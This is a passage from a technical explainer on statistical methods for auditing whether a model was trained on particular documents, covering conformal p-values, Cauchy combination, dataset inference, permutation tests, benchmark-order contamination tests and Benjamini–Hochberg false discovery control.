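where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,E)$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials with success probability $E$. With 99 documents, $E = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the largest $k$ that works is 2. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that the real rate is no more than 5% must therefore reject only when $p \le 0.02$. Larger calibration sets make this precaution much cheaper:

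| Calibration documents | Standard deviation of the realised rate at level 0.05 | 95th percentile of that rate | Cut-off for 95% confidence in a rate of at most 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 0.022 | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| 999 | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.039 |
| 9,999 | 0.002 | 0.054 | 0.046 |

This works for a single level chosen in advance. Auditors often want to report the p-value itself, or to feed many p-values into a further procedure that sets its own threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, construct adjusted p-values for this purpose. Their *calibration-conditional* p-value $p^{c}$ satisfies, for every non-member,

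$$\Pr\Big[\Pr\big[p^{c} \le t \mid \text{calibration set}\big] \le t \ \text{ for all } t \in (0,1)\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is the realised false positive rate at level $t$ for one calibration set, and the outer probability is over the draw of that set. Bates and colleagues explain the difference in terms of researchers who each collect their own calibration data. The ordinary conformal p-value is valid on average across all of them, while the adjusted one is valid for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of them.

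The adjustment replaces each possible p-value $k/(n+1)$ below 1 with a larger number $b_k$ and leaves a p-value of 1 unchanged. The auditor chooses $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the $k$th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers is at most $b_k$ for every $k$ at once. The realised rate at rank $k$ behaves like the $k$th smallest of these numbers, so $b_k$ is an upper bound on it with the same probability. Because the bounds hold together, the auditor may pick the level after seeing the data.

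This adjustment reduces the test's power. The bound for $k=1$ alone requires $b_1 \ge 1 - \delta^{1/n}$. With 99 calibration documents and $\delta = 0.05$, the smallest p-value the auditor can report is about 0.03, three times the ordinary minimum of 0.01. With 999 documents, it is about 0.003.

These bounds also require the calibration documents to be independent draws, a stronger condition than exchangeability. Ninety-nine reports on the same election share names and phrases, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. They contain less information than 99 unrelated articles, so the Beta distribution would understate how much the realised rate can vary. Even so, for an accusation based on one small calibration set, the adjusted p-value is better to present, for the same reason that a per-model guarantee is more useful than an average over models.

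An average over documents can also hide differences between groups. In Vovk's example, a 5% error rate is 10% for men and 0% for women. In an audit, the groups might be press releases and poems. Comparing each document only with calibration documents in its own category, and replacing $n$ in the formula with their number, makes the guarantee hold within each category. However, 999 documents split evenly over ten categories leave only about 100 for each comparison. Vovk also shows a limit to this refinement in the related problem of predicting labels, where an exact guarantee for every individual object generally makes the predictions too vague to use.

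### Combining the passages of a long document

A novel or a scientific paper may be too long to score in one piece, so auditors split it into passages and need a rule for combining the passage scores into one document score. The evidence of membership may be concentrated in a few passages.

Averaging passage scores, the obvious way to combine them, dilutes the evidence from a strong passage. For example, a document might have eight passages, one with a p-value of 0.001 relative to non-member passages and the others with p-values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If non-member passage scores are normally distributed, the strong passage scores 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, and the other seven scores average to the mean. The average of all eight is only 0.39 standard deviations above the mean. About 14% of non-member documents with eight independent passages would have an average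 at least that high.

Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, proposed a rule that keeps the strong passage visible. They developed it for genetics, where a few of many genetic variants may be related to a disease. For a document with $J$ passages and equal weights, the combined score is

$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \tan\big((0.5 - p_j)\pi\big).$$

The tangent is 0 when $p_j = 0.5$ and is close to $1/(\pi p_j)$ when $p_j$ is small, so it grows quickly as the evidence gets stronger. In the example, the strong passage contributes 318.3 and the other seven sum to 0, which gives $T = 318.3/8 \approx 39.8$.

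If each $p_j$ is uniform between 0 and 1, each tangent follows the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. An average of independent standard Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one. The same is trivially true if all the variables are equal. Liu and Xie therefore convert $T$ to a p-value with the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}.$$

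For $T = 39.8$ this is about 0.008, compared with 0.14 for the average.

The Cauchy rule is worse when the evidence is weak but spread across all the passages. If all eight passages have a p-value of 0.1, the Cauchy rule returns 0.1, while averaging the bell-curve scores gives about 0.00014 if the passages are independent. Under the Cauchy rule, a passage that looks very unlike training data can also cancel strong evidence from another, since a p-value of 0.999 contributes −318.3. Which rule detects more therefore depends on whether the evidence is concentrated in a few passages or spread across many. Niu and colleagues split scientific papers into eight passages of 1,024 tokens and found that, at a 1% false positive rate, the Cauchy rule detected 15.6% of members and averaging detected 7.4%.

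The p-value of 0.008 in the example should not be used in an accusation as it stands. Passages in one document share a topic and a style, so their p-values are neither independent nor identical. For p-values between those two extremes, Liu and Xie proved only that the formula becomes accurate as the significance level approaches zero, assuming that every pair of underlying test statistics follows a two-dimensional normal distribution.

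At ordinary significance levels, the error can be large. *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test* (Ota, 2026) simulated tests that combined 20,000 or 80,000 p-values, all subject to a common influence. With correlations of only 0.07 to 0.10 between the underlying statistics, a nominal 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis more than 15% of the time. Few documents have that many passages, so the size of the error doesn't carry over directly to audits. But the result shows that the formula is not safe under every kind of dependence.

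In an audit, the passage p-values come from ranks in a finite collection of non-member passages, and every passage in the document is compared with the same collection. If that collection happens to score unusually low, all the p-values are too small together. A passage that scores below the whole collection gets a p-value of 1, which would make its tangent minus infinity. Niu and colleagues prevent this by limiting the p-values to a range slightly narrower than 0 to 1, which also changes the distribution of $T$.

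They deal with all of these problems by treating $T$ as another membership score. They compute it for each document in a fresh calibration set of whole non-member documents, using the same passage length and reference passages, and rank the suspect's $T$ among the results. If two of 99 calibration documents have a $T$ of at least 39.8, the suspect's p-value is 3/100, whatever the Cauchy formula gives. The passage p-values no longer have to be valid, because they are only used to compute a fixed score. The auditor also doesn't need to model how the passages depend on each other, because the calibration documents have the same kind of dependence.

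Calibrating on whole documents uses up non-members quickly. BookTection, a benchmark that Niu and colleagues use, has 60 non-member books with roughly 34 passages each, or about 2,000 passages. Ranking a single passage among them all would allow p-values as low as 0.0005, but passages from the same book are too similar for that ranking to be valid. If the auditor ranks whole books instead, the smallest possible p-value is 1/61, or about 0.016, even with all 60 books in the calibration set.

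## Testing whether a collection was used at all

Strong evidence about a single book requires many known non-members. A publisher with a whole catalogue can often get stronger evidence by testing whether the developer used any of it. This is usually called *dataset inference*, and it doesn't identify which items the developer used.

### Why weak signals add up

Suppose training on a document raises its membership score by 0.2 standard deviations on average. The scores of members and non-members then overlap almost completely. The AUC is about 0.56, and a test with a 1% false positive rate detects only 1.7% of members.

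As in the OLMo experiment, averaging over many documents makes a weak signal easier to detect. If $n$ suspect documents and $n$ known non-members have independent scores with the same spread, the expected difference between the two averages, in units of its standard error, is

$$0.2\sqrt{n/2}.$$

With 100 documents in each group, this is 1.4, and a test at the 1% level detects the use 18% of the time. With 1,000 in each group, it is 4.5, and the test detects the use 98% of the time.

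The same arithmetic applies to score differences that have nothing to do with training. If the suspect documents score 0.2 standard deviations higher because of their topic, a test at the 1% level on 1,000 documents that the developer never used results in a false accusation 98% of the time, and adding more documents raises that rate.

### Dataset inference on image classifiers

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, introduced the idea for a slightly different dispute, in which a company suspects a rival of stealing its model or its private training data. They used a simple linear classifier to show why aggregation helps. Each input has some informative features and $D$ features of pure noise, and the classifier trains on $m$ examples. Training fits a little of the noise, which moves the training examples further from the decision boundary, the border between the classes.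 An auditor who sees one example guesses its membership correctly with probability

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{D}{2m}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. This falls towards 1/2 as the training set grows. An owner who averages over the whole training set reaches the right verdict with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{D/8})$, which doesn't depend on $m$. With 50,000 examples and 900 noise features, the guess about one example is only a few points better than a coin flip, while the verdict on the whole set is wrong about once in $10^{26}$ cases.

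For real image classifiers, the procedure has three steps:

1. The owner estimates how far each image lies from the decision boundary. If the suspect model returns only labels, the owner adds random noise to the image in growing steps until the label changes. Thirty repetitions give 30 distances per image.
2. On the owner's own model, the owner trains a small network to turn these distances into a score that separates the private training images from public ones.
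3. The owner computes the scores on the suspect model and compares the private and public images with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by an estimate of its standard error. The null hypothesis is that the private images do not look more like training data, on average, than the public ones.

With 10 private CIFAR-10 images, the p-value was about $10^{-10}$ for a model with a different architecture trained on the stolen data, and 0.675 for an independent control model. In most of the theft scenarios that Maini and colleagues tried, fewer than 50 images were enough to detect the theft at the 1% significance level.

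Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) noticed in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that the control model had trained on the same public images that the test used for comparison. This made a false accusation less likely, so dataset inference looked safer than it was.

In a fairer control, Szyller and colleagues split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random, gave half to the owner and trained a third party's model on the other half. With 10 of the owner's images, the test wrongly indicated that this model had used the owner's data, with a p-value of about $10^{-8}$. On the related dataset CIFAR-100, the p-value was about $10^{-2}$. Testing more images strengthened the false positive, which persisted even with a larger scoring network or more data to train it.

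Their explanation is that models trained on different samples from one distribution place any given image at a similar distance from the boundary. They also showed that the theoretical guarantee depends on revealing most of the private data. If the owner tests only $k$ of the $m$ training examples, the false positive rate in the linear model is $1-\Phi(\sqrt{kD/8m})$. With 50,000 training examples and 10 noise features, the rate is still 31% after the owner reveals 10,000 examples.

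But similarity between models doesn't fully explain a p-value of $10^{-8}$. If the private and public images were exchangeable and the scoring rule came from separate data, an innocent model's scores for the two groups should differ only by chance. The method fits its scoring rule to images from the two sets it later compares. This may be part of the problem, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

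A thief can also evade the test. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the stolen images with adversarial training, which makes a classifier's labels resistant to small perturbations. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10, and the model lost about six percentage points of accuracy.

### Dataset inference for language models

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to text in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They found that no single membership score worked on every kind of text. A score based on replacing words with synonyms did well on philosophy papers, but scores that succeeded on one kind of text could do worse than chance on another. Their method therefore computes 52 scores, many of them overlapping, and learns how to weight them for the collection being audited.

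1. The owner supplies the suspect texts and a held-out set that the developer could not have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The auditor splits both sets into parts A and B.
2. On part A, the auditor computes the 52 scores and fits a linear regression that separates suspect texts from held-out ones.
3. The auditor freezes the weights and uses them to give each text in part B a single score $s$, oriented here so that larger values indicate membership.
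4. A one-sided t-test compares the averages in part B:

$$t = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{suspect}} - \bar{s}_{\text{held-out}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{suspect}}/n + v_{\text{held-out}}/n'}},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the scores in each group, and $n$ and $n'$ are the group sizes. The null hypothesis in words is that the developer did not use the suspect texts. The hypothesis that the t-test actually examines is that their mean score is no higher than that of the held-out texts.

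The two hypotheses match only if the suspect and held-out texts are independent draws from the same distribution and the developer never had the held-out set. As in the conformal method, the split into A and B keeps chance patterns fitted by the regression from counting as evidence. The split does not protect against real differences between the suspect and held-out texts, because the regression fits any such difference, whether or not training caused it.

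Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, has public training and validation splits. With 1,000 texts from each split, the p-value for the largest model was below 0.1 on all 20 subsets of the Pile, and often below $10^{-30}$. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. To look for false positives, they compared two halves of each validation split, and every p-value was above 0.1.

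A threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, but their way of combining results makes it stricter than it looks. They repeat the test on ten random splits and report

$$p_{\text{combined}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i).$$

The combined p-value is never smaller than the largest of the ten. For example, ten p-values of 0.2 combine to 0.89. The conservative formula and the well-matched data therefore both help explain the absence of false positives.

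Later versions keep this design and change the scores. Dubiński and colleagues' CDI (2025) audits diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. According to *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025), CDI computes membership scores designed for diffusion models and combines them with a linear model. CDI needs held-out images for the same reason the text version needs held-out texts. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a version for services that return only text.

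*Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for models that learn by filling in hidden parts of images or sentences. The test needs only feature vectors, the lists of numbers with which a model represents an input. The owner trains a decoder to reconstruct the hidden parts of the feature vectors, then compares its errors on published and private data. The null hypothesis is that the errors on private data are no larger. The test rejected this hypothesis for ten image models trained on ImageNet and four language models trained on WikiText.

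Those p-values may be too small. The t-test treats 30 random samples of 1,024 items as 30 independent measurements, but all the samples come from the same two pools. The owner could shrink the p-value by drawing more samples from those pools, without adding new data.

### When the held-out set does not match

Zhao and colleagues tried the 2024 method under conditions that should have suited it. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450. They then tested posts the model had never seen, using other unseen posts as the held-out set. Every test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the tested posts, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

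They attribute this to differences in topic between posts. The random shuffle made the posts exchangeable, but the test compared passages, with 5 to 25 taken from each post. Passages from one post resemble each other, but the t-test treats them as independent. Suppose each post supplies 25 passages and the scores of any two from the same post have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 5.8 times what the t-test assumes, and a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of about 25%. If passages from the same post end up in both A and B, the regression can also learn that post's topic from A and detect it in B.

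Few owners have a suitable held-out set, so Zhao and colleagues proposed generating one. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect texts worked badly, because a small classifier could distinguish the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 99%. Instead, they fine-tuned a language model on part of the owner's text and had it continue short openings taken from the rest. The real continuations served as the suspect set and the generated ones as the held-out set. The same kind of classifier distinguished these two sets with an AUC of only 52%.

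Even a small difference between human and machine text can produce a false accusation, so the auditor trains two classifiers to distinguish real continuations from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses membership scores from the model under audit. The null hypothesis is that adding the scores does not help distinguish the two kinds of continuation.

On the blog posts, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for members and 0.13 for non-members. On 16 subsets of the Pile, all the member sets had p-values below 0.05 and all the non-member sets had p-values above it. But four non-member sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, and would have been false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

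The correction relies on the text classifier capturing every relevant difference between real and generated text. A model's loss is computed from the text, so a large language model's scores may reflect signs of machine writing that a small classifier misses. The scores would then help separate real from generated text even when the developer never used the real texts.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) later stress-tested both versions on 25 models, along with CoDeC, a contamination score with no error guarantee. The results were discouraging for both versions, and only 201 of the 335 verdicts overall were correct.

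The synthetic version needs far more text than a typical benchmark contains. With 2,000 texts from each of four Pile subsets, the generated continuations were easy to recognize (AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90), and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. When Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test with continuations released by Zhao and colleagues, whose generator had trained on nearly the full subsets, the method was right in 23 of 32 cases. All nine errors were failures to detect text that had been used in training. This suggests that the synthetic version may suit the owner of a large archive, but not the author of one book or benchmark.

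The 2024 version failed in a more dangerous way, by flagging data that the developer had not used. Zarzecki and colleagues applied it to three sizes of OLMo 2, whose developer had trained on the training split of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but not on those of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. They used each benchmark's test split as the held-out set. The method flagged all three training splits at every model size. They suggest this happened because the training and test splits differ in difficulty, style or construction.

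The method also flagged Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 models on GSM8K, but not Google's Gemma 3. Nobody outside these companies knows which of the models were trained on the benchmark. Given the errors on MMLU and DROP, the flags alone are poor evidence that Alibaba or Meta trained on it.

### Permutation tests and the energy statistic

An auditor can replace the t-test with a permutation test, which doesn't assume that the scores are independent or that their averages follow a bell curve.

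1. Fix the scoring rule on separate data, then score the suspect documents and the comparison documents.
2. Compute a statistic $\mathcal{E}_{\text{obs}}$ that measures how much the two groups of scores differ.
3. Pool the scores, reassign the labels "suspect" and "comparison" at random while keeping the group sizes, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this $B$ times to get $\mathcal{E}_1, \dots, \mathcal{E}_B$.
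4. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \mathcal{E}_b \ge \mathcal{E}_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, all the scores are exchangeable, so the real labels are no more likely than the random ones to give a large difference, and the p-value is valid for the same reason as a conformal p-value. This holds for any statistic and any number of permutations, but the auditor has to shuffle the units that are exchangeable. In the blog experiment, these were whole posts, so a test that shuffled posts, with one score per post, would have been valid. Shuffling individual passages would have been invalid for the same reason as the t-test.

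Niu and colleagues use this procedure with the energy statistic, which compares distances between scores. Let $U$ and $U'$ be the scores of two documents drawn independently from the suspect population, and $V$ and $V'$ the scores of two drawn from the comparison population. The energy discrepancy is

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathbb{E}|U-V| - \mathbb{E}|U-U'| - \mathbb{E}|V-V'|.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The auditor estimates it by averaging the distances between the observed scores.

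This statistic can detect differences that a t-test misses. Suppose half the suspect documents score −1 and half score 1, while every comparison document scores 0. Both averages are 0, so a t-test finds nothing. A suspect score and a comparison score are always 1 apart. Two random suspect scores are 2 apart half the time and equal otherwise, so their average distance is 1. The energy discrepancy is therefore $2 - 1 - 0 = 1$.

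The score distributions could differ in shape if the developer used only part of a collection, or if the model memorized a few documents and learned little from the rest. The average score might then barely move while a few scores rise sharply. Niu and colleagues convert their Cauchy document scores to numbers between 0 and 1 before applying the statistic, since a few enormous values would otherwise dominate the distances. In their tests on scientific papers, the statistic flagged about three-quarters of 30-paper collections in which half the papers were members.

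The energy test's wider sensitivity also makes a rejection harder to interpret. The test can reject because the suspect documents' scores are lower or less spread out than those of the comparison documents. Neither is a natural sign of training, so the auditor should also check the direction of the difference.

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the two sets of scores have different distributions. This is evidence of use if the comparison documents' scores represent how the suspect documents would have scored had the developer not used them. If the training and test questions really do differ, a permutation test would not have prevented the false accusations over MMLU and DROP. It would have given an exact p-value for the hypothesis that the two sets of scores have the same distribution, rather than the hypothesis that the developer did not use the suspect documents.

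### Testing the order of a benchmark

For some collections, an auditor can compare a file with shuffled versions of itself instead of using comparison documents. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) does this for benchmarks, whose questions are often in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than any other, but one that trained on it may have learned which question follows which. It would then predict each question better when it comes after the same question as in the published file.

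The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark. The main assumption is that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely at publication. The auditor joins the questions in their published order, computes the text's log-probability under the model, and repeats this for random shuffles.

Suppose that the published order of a 200-question benchmark has a log-probability of −41,250. The auditor makes 99 shuffles, and two of them have a log-probability of −41,250 or higher. The p-value is

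$$p = \frac{1+2}{99+1} = 0.03.$$

If the model had never seen the file, the published order would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, apart from ties. Its chance of ranking in the top three would be at most 3%.

This error probability is an average over the orders in which the creators could have published the file, with the model and the questions fixed. The guarantee therefore holds for each model separately and concerns only this benchmark, not a wider population. Difficult or unusual questions cannot cause a false accusation by themselves, because every shuffle contains the same questions.

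As with calibration documents, the basic test needs a great many shuffles to produce a very small p-value. It can also miss a real preference for the published order, because a model may give some shuffles a high probability for unrelated reasons, such as placing similar questions next to each other. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a version that cuts the file into $r$ consecutive pieces, or shards. For each shard $i$, the auditor shuffles the questions within it and computes

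$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled order}).$$

A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average of $s_1, \dots, s_r$ is above zero. The published order now only has to do better than average across many shards, rather than beat nearly every shuffle. But the guarantee becomes approximate, and its proof assumes that the questions are independent draws from one distribution.

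To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten benchmark files, most of which had about 1,000 questions or fewer. They included each file between 1 and 100 times. The table shows some of the results, using 100 shuffles for the basic test and 50 shards for the sharded test.

| Benchmark | Copies in the training data | Basic p-value | Sharded p-value |
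| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 10 | about 0.01 | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | about 0.01 | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ |

The test detected every file that appeared at least 10 times and none that appeared once. In a second model, trained on one, two, four or seven copies of each file, detection became reliable at around four copies. The threshold may be lower for larger models because they memorize more. But a developer who removes duplicates from the training data could leave too little signal for the test.

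Oren and colleagues also audited four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found little evidence of contamination. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the science benchmark AI2-ARC. They called this result borderline because they had run many tests.

The guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. A file might number its questions or place near-identical questions together, and a model could then find the published order more predictable without having seen the file. Oren and colleagues checked for this by running the test on models that could not have trained on the benchmarks, including BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical text from PubMed. These controls gave positive results for 14 of MMLU's 57 files. Oren and colleagues excluded those files and found mild signs of contamination in LLaMA2 and Mistral on the rest, but said that the result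 was no longer a proof because they had selected the files by a rule of thumb. A benchmark's creators can prevent the problem by shuffling the questions before publication and saying so.

Other failures reduce power without causing false accusations. If the developer shuffled the questions before training, or the model learned them from websites that list them in another order, training does not make the published order more probable under the model, no matter how well the model can answer the questions. The test also cannot detect training on the sources that the creators drew their questions from.

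## Listing the documents that were used, with a bounded share of false accusations

A publisher who has shown that a developer used part of an archive may still have to identify the specific articles. *High-Power Training Data Identification with Provable Statistical Guarantees* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites a July 2025 lawsuit in which the film company Strike 3 accused Meta of infringing at least 2,396 films, with potential damages of more than $350 million. That is about $146,000 per film, so wrongly listing even a few films would matter.

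### Why a low false positive rate is not enough

Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 articles, of which the developer used 100, and the test performs as well as the one Niu and colleagues built for scientific papers. That test detects 15.6% of members (documents used in training) at a false positive rate of 1%. The publisher's test would flag about 15.6 of the 100 members and 9 of the 900 non-members, so more than a third of the flagged articles would be false accusations.

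The share of wrong entries depends on how many of the candidates are members. If that fraction is $\pi$ and the test has power $\beta$ at a false positive rate of $a$, the share is roughly

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,a}{(1-\pi)\,a + \pi\beta}.$$

About 6% of the articles flagged by the same test are non-members if 500 of the 1,000 articles are members, but about 86% are non-members if only 10 are members.

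A much stronger test doesn't remove the problem. Liu and colleagues imagine an audit of one million candidates, 1,000 of them members, using a test with 80% power and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The auditor flags 800 members and 999 non-members, so 55.5% of the list is wrong.

A stricter threshold would help, but the auditor can't calculate how strict it should be without knowing how many members there are. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) doesn't need that number because it calculates the threshold from the p-values.

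### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The auditor computes a p-value for each of $m$ candidate documents and chooses a level $q$ for the false discovery rate. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest rank $r$ for which $p_{(r)} \le rq/m$.
3. List the documents with the $r$ smallest p-values. If no rank qualifies, list nothing.

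Here is the calculation for ten documents at a level of 0.1. The p-values could come from a calibration set of 199 documents, since they are all multiples of 1/200. The last column is for a variant discussed below.

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off ($0.01 \times$ rank) | p-value × 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.021 |
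| 5 | 0.060 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.126 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.204 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.288 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.426 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.558 |

The fourth p-value is below its cut-off and all the later ones are above theirs, so the auditor lists four documents.

The cut-offs come from an estimate of how many entries are wrong. If the auditor lists every document with a p-value of at most $t$, the expected number of non-members on the list is at most $mt$, because each non-member's p-value is that small with probability at most $t$. For the list of four, $t$ is 0.035, so the estimate is 0.35 wrong entries, or 8.75% of the list. Adding the fifth document would raise it to 0.6 wrong entries, or 12%. The procedure selects the longest list whose estimated share of wrong entries is at most $q$.

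A document can therefore be listed even if its p-value is above the cut-off for its own rank. If the two smallest p-values were both 0.015 instead of 0.005 and 0.010, the first would exceed its cut-off of 0.01, but the fourth would still meet its own, so all four documents would be listed.

Under the older Bonferroni correction, the auditor lists only documents with a p-value of at most $q/m$, which is 0.01 in the example and gives a list of two documents. This list is shorter, but its guarantee is stronger because the probability of even one false accusation is at most 10%. Benjamini–Hochberg allows some false accusations as long as their expected share of the list is small, which suits a publisher seeking payment for a large archive better than an author whose whole case concerns one book.

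The difference disappears when the developer used none of the candidates. Any entry on the list is then wrong, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of listing anything. If the rate is controlled at 10%, a publisher whose archive the developer never used has up to a 10% chance of producing a list of false accusations.

### Why a shared calibration set does not break the bound

The auditor compares every candidate with the same calibration documents, so the p-values depend on each other. For example, with two non-members, one calibration document and no ties, each non-member gets a p-value of 1/2 if it outscores the calibration document and 1 otherwise. Each p-value is 1/2 with probability 1/2. Both are 1/2 whenever the calibration document has the lowest of the three scores, which happens with probability 1/3. If the p-values were independent, that probability would be 1/4.

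The simplest proof of the Benjamini–Hochberg bound assumes independent p-values and doesn't cover this case. The bound survives because the dependence is positive, in the sense that a calibration set that makes one non-member look suspicious tends to make the others look suspicious too. Niu and colleagues prove that, with $m_0$ non-members among the $m$ candidates,

$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \frac{m_0}{m}\,q \le q.$$

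We can bound the expected share of false accusations by considering one non-member, $i$, at a time. Let $R$ be the length of the list. Document $i$ contributes $1/R$ to this share if it is listed and 0 if it isn't, so it is enough to show that its expected contribution is at most $q/m$.

We pool the score of $i$ with the $n$ calibration scores, and hold this pool and the other candidates' scores fixed. By exchangeability, $i$ is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ scores in the pool. If $i$ swaps its score for a higher one in the pool, its p-value falls and its old score goes into the calibration set. This can lower the other candidates' p-values but never raise them, so the list can only stay the same or get longer.

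Let $p^*$ be the largest p-value with which $i$ would still be listed, and $R^*$ the length of the list in that case. Whenever $i$ is listed, its p-value is at most $p^*$ and the list has at least $R^*$ entries. The expected contribution is therefore at most

$$\frac{\Pr[p_i \le p^*]}{R^*} \le \frac{p^*}{R^*} \le \frac{q}{m}.$$

The last step holds because the procedure lists a document only if its p-value is at most $qR/m$. Summing over the $m_0$ non-members gives the bound.

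This argument holds the model and the scoring rule fixed, so the guarantee is per-model and averages over the draw of the calibration documents and non-member candidates. These documents and candidates must be exchangeable even given the members' scores, because those scores help set the cut-off. This assumption is slightly stronger than the one needed for a single document's p-value.

The bound applies only to the average share of false accusations. Positive dependence makes the errors cluster, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a list with many false accusations, offset in the average by calibration sets that produce few or none.

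### Fixing the candidates in advance

The publisher has to choose the candidates before seeing any p-values, because adding easy cases lengthens the list. Suppose the publisher in the example adds ten famous works that the developer admits to having used, each with a p-value of 0.005. With 20 candidates, the document with a p-value of 0.060 has rank 15 and a cut-off of 0.075, so it goes on the list. The guarantee still holds for all 15 entries together, but the estimated share of false accusations among the five from the original ten is now 12%.

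Acting on only part of the finished list causes a similar problem. At a level of 10%, a list of 40 works should contain, on average, at most about four wrong entries. If the publisher sues over only the four most valuable works, the guarantee no longer limits the share of wrong accusations among them, and all four could be wrong.

### How many calibration documents a list needs

With $n$ calibration documents, no p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$. To list a single document when no other candidate stands out, the auditor needs a p-value of at most $q/m$, and so

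$$n + 1 \ge \frac{m}{q}.$$

Listing one article among 1,000 at a level of 10% requires at least 9,999 calibration documents. Listing $k$ documents together is easier because the cut-off is $k$ times higher, so $n+1$ only has to reach $m/(kq)$. With 999 calibration documents, the auditor will list either nothing or at least ten articles. A list of exactly ten is possible only if all ten score higher than every calibration document.

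This helps explain some very low power figures. Liu and colleagues tested lists on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts, with about 398 calibration texts and 858 candidates, 460 of them members. At a level of 10%, any non-empty list from the standard procedure must have at least 22 entries. For one of their three language models, lists based on a perplexity score included only 0.46% of members on average, or about two texts, so most trials must have ended with an empty list.

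### Estimating how many candidates are non-members

Because the false discovery rate is at most $(m_0/m)\,q$, an auditor who knew the share of non-members among the candidates, $m_0/m$, could list more documents. If that share is 60%, the procedure at a level of 10% keeps the false discovery rate at or below 6%. The auditor could multiply every p-value by 0.6 before applying the procedure, which would raise the limit back to 10%.

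The auditor can estimate the share from the large p-values. Non-members' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should be above 0.5, while members' p-values are rarely that large. In the ten-document example, two p-values are above 0.5. An estimator that the statistician John Storey proposed in 2002 adds one to this count as a precaution:

$$\hat{\pi}_0 = \frac{1 + 2}{10 \times 0.5} = 0.6.$$

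After scaling, the fifth p-value is 0.036, below its cut-off of 0.05, while the sixth is still too large. The auditor now lists five documents instead of four.

If the estimate is too low, the list will contain too many errors. If nine of the ten candidates were really non-members, scaling by 0.6 would raise the bound to $0.1 \times 0.9/0.6$, or 15%. Ten documents are far too few for a reliable estimate.

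Liu and colleagues built Provable Training Data Identification (PTDI) on this idea. Their 2025 version compares the number of candidates with the number of calibration documents in a range of scores where members are rare. A revised version, presented at ICML 2026, instead estimates how densely the candidates' p-values cluster just below 1. In principle, any members with p-values there can only raise the estimate, which shortens the list.

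Both versions describe the resulting control as "strict", but their theorems differ. The 2025 bound is stated for any number of documents. The 2026 bound, a false discovery rate of at most $q$, is stated only for the limit as the number of candidates tends to infinity, so it gives no exact guarantee for an audit of a few hundred articles.

The gap seems modest in practice. When 10% of the candidates were members and the score was perplexity, the new estimator had a typical error of about 0.13. If the estimate of the non-member share were too low by this amount, a 10% bound would rise to about 12%. In the experiments, the false discovery rate, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data, stayed at or below the target. But an auditor who wants a bound that holds exactly should use the unscaled p-values.

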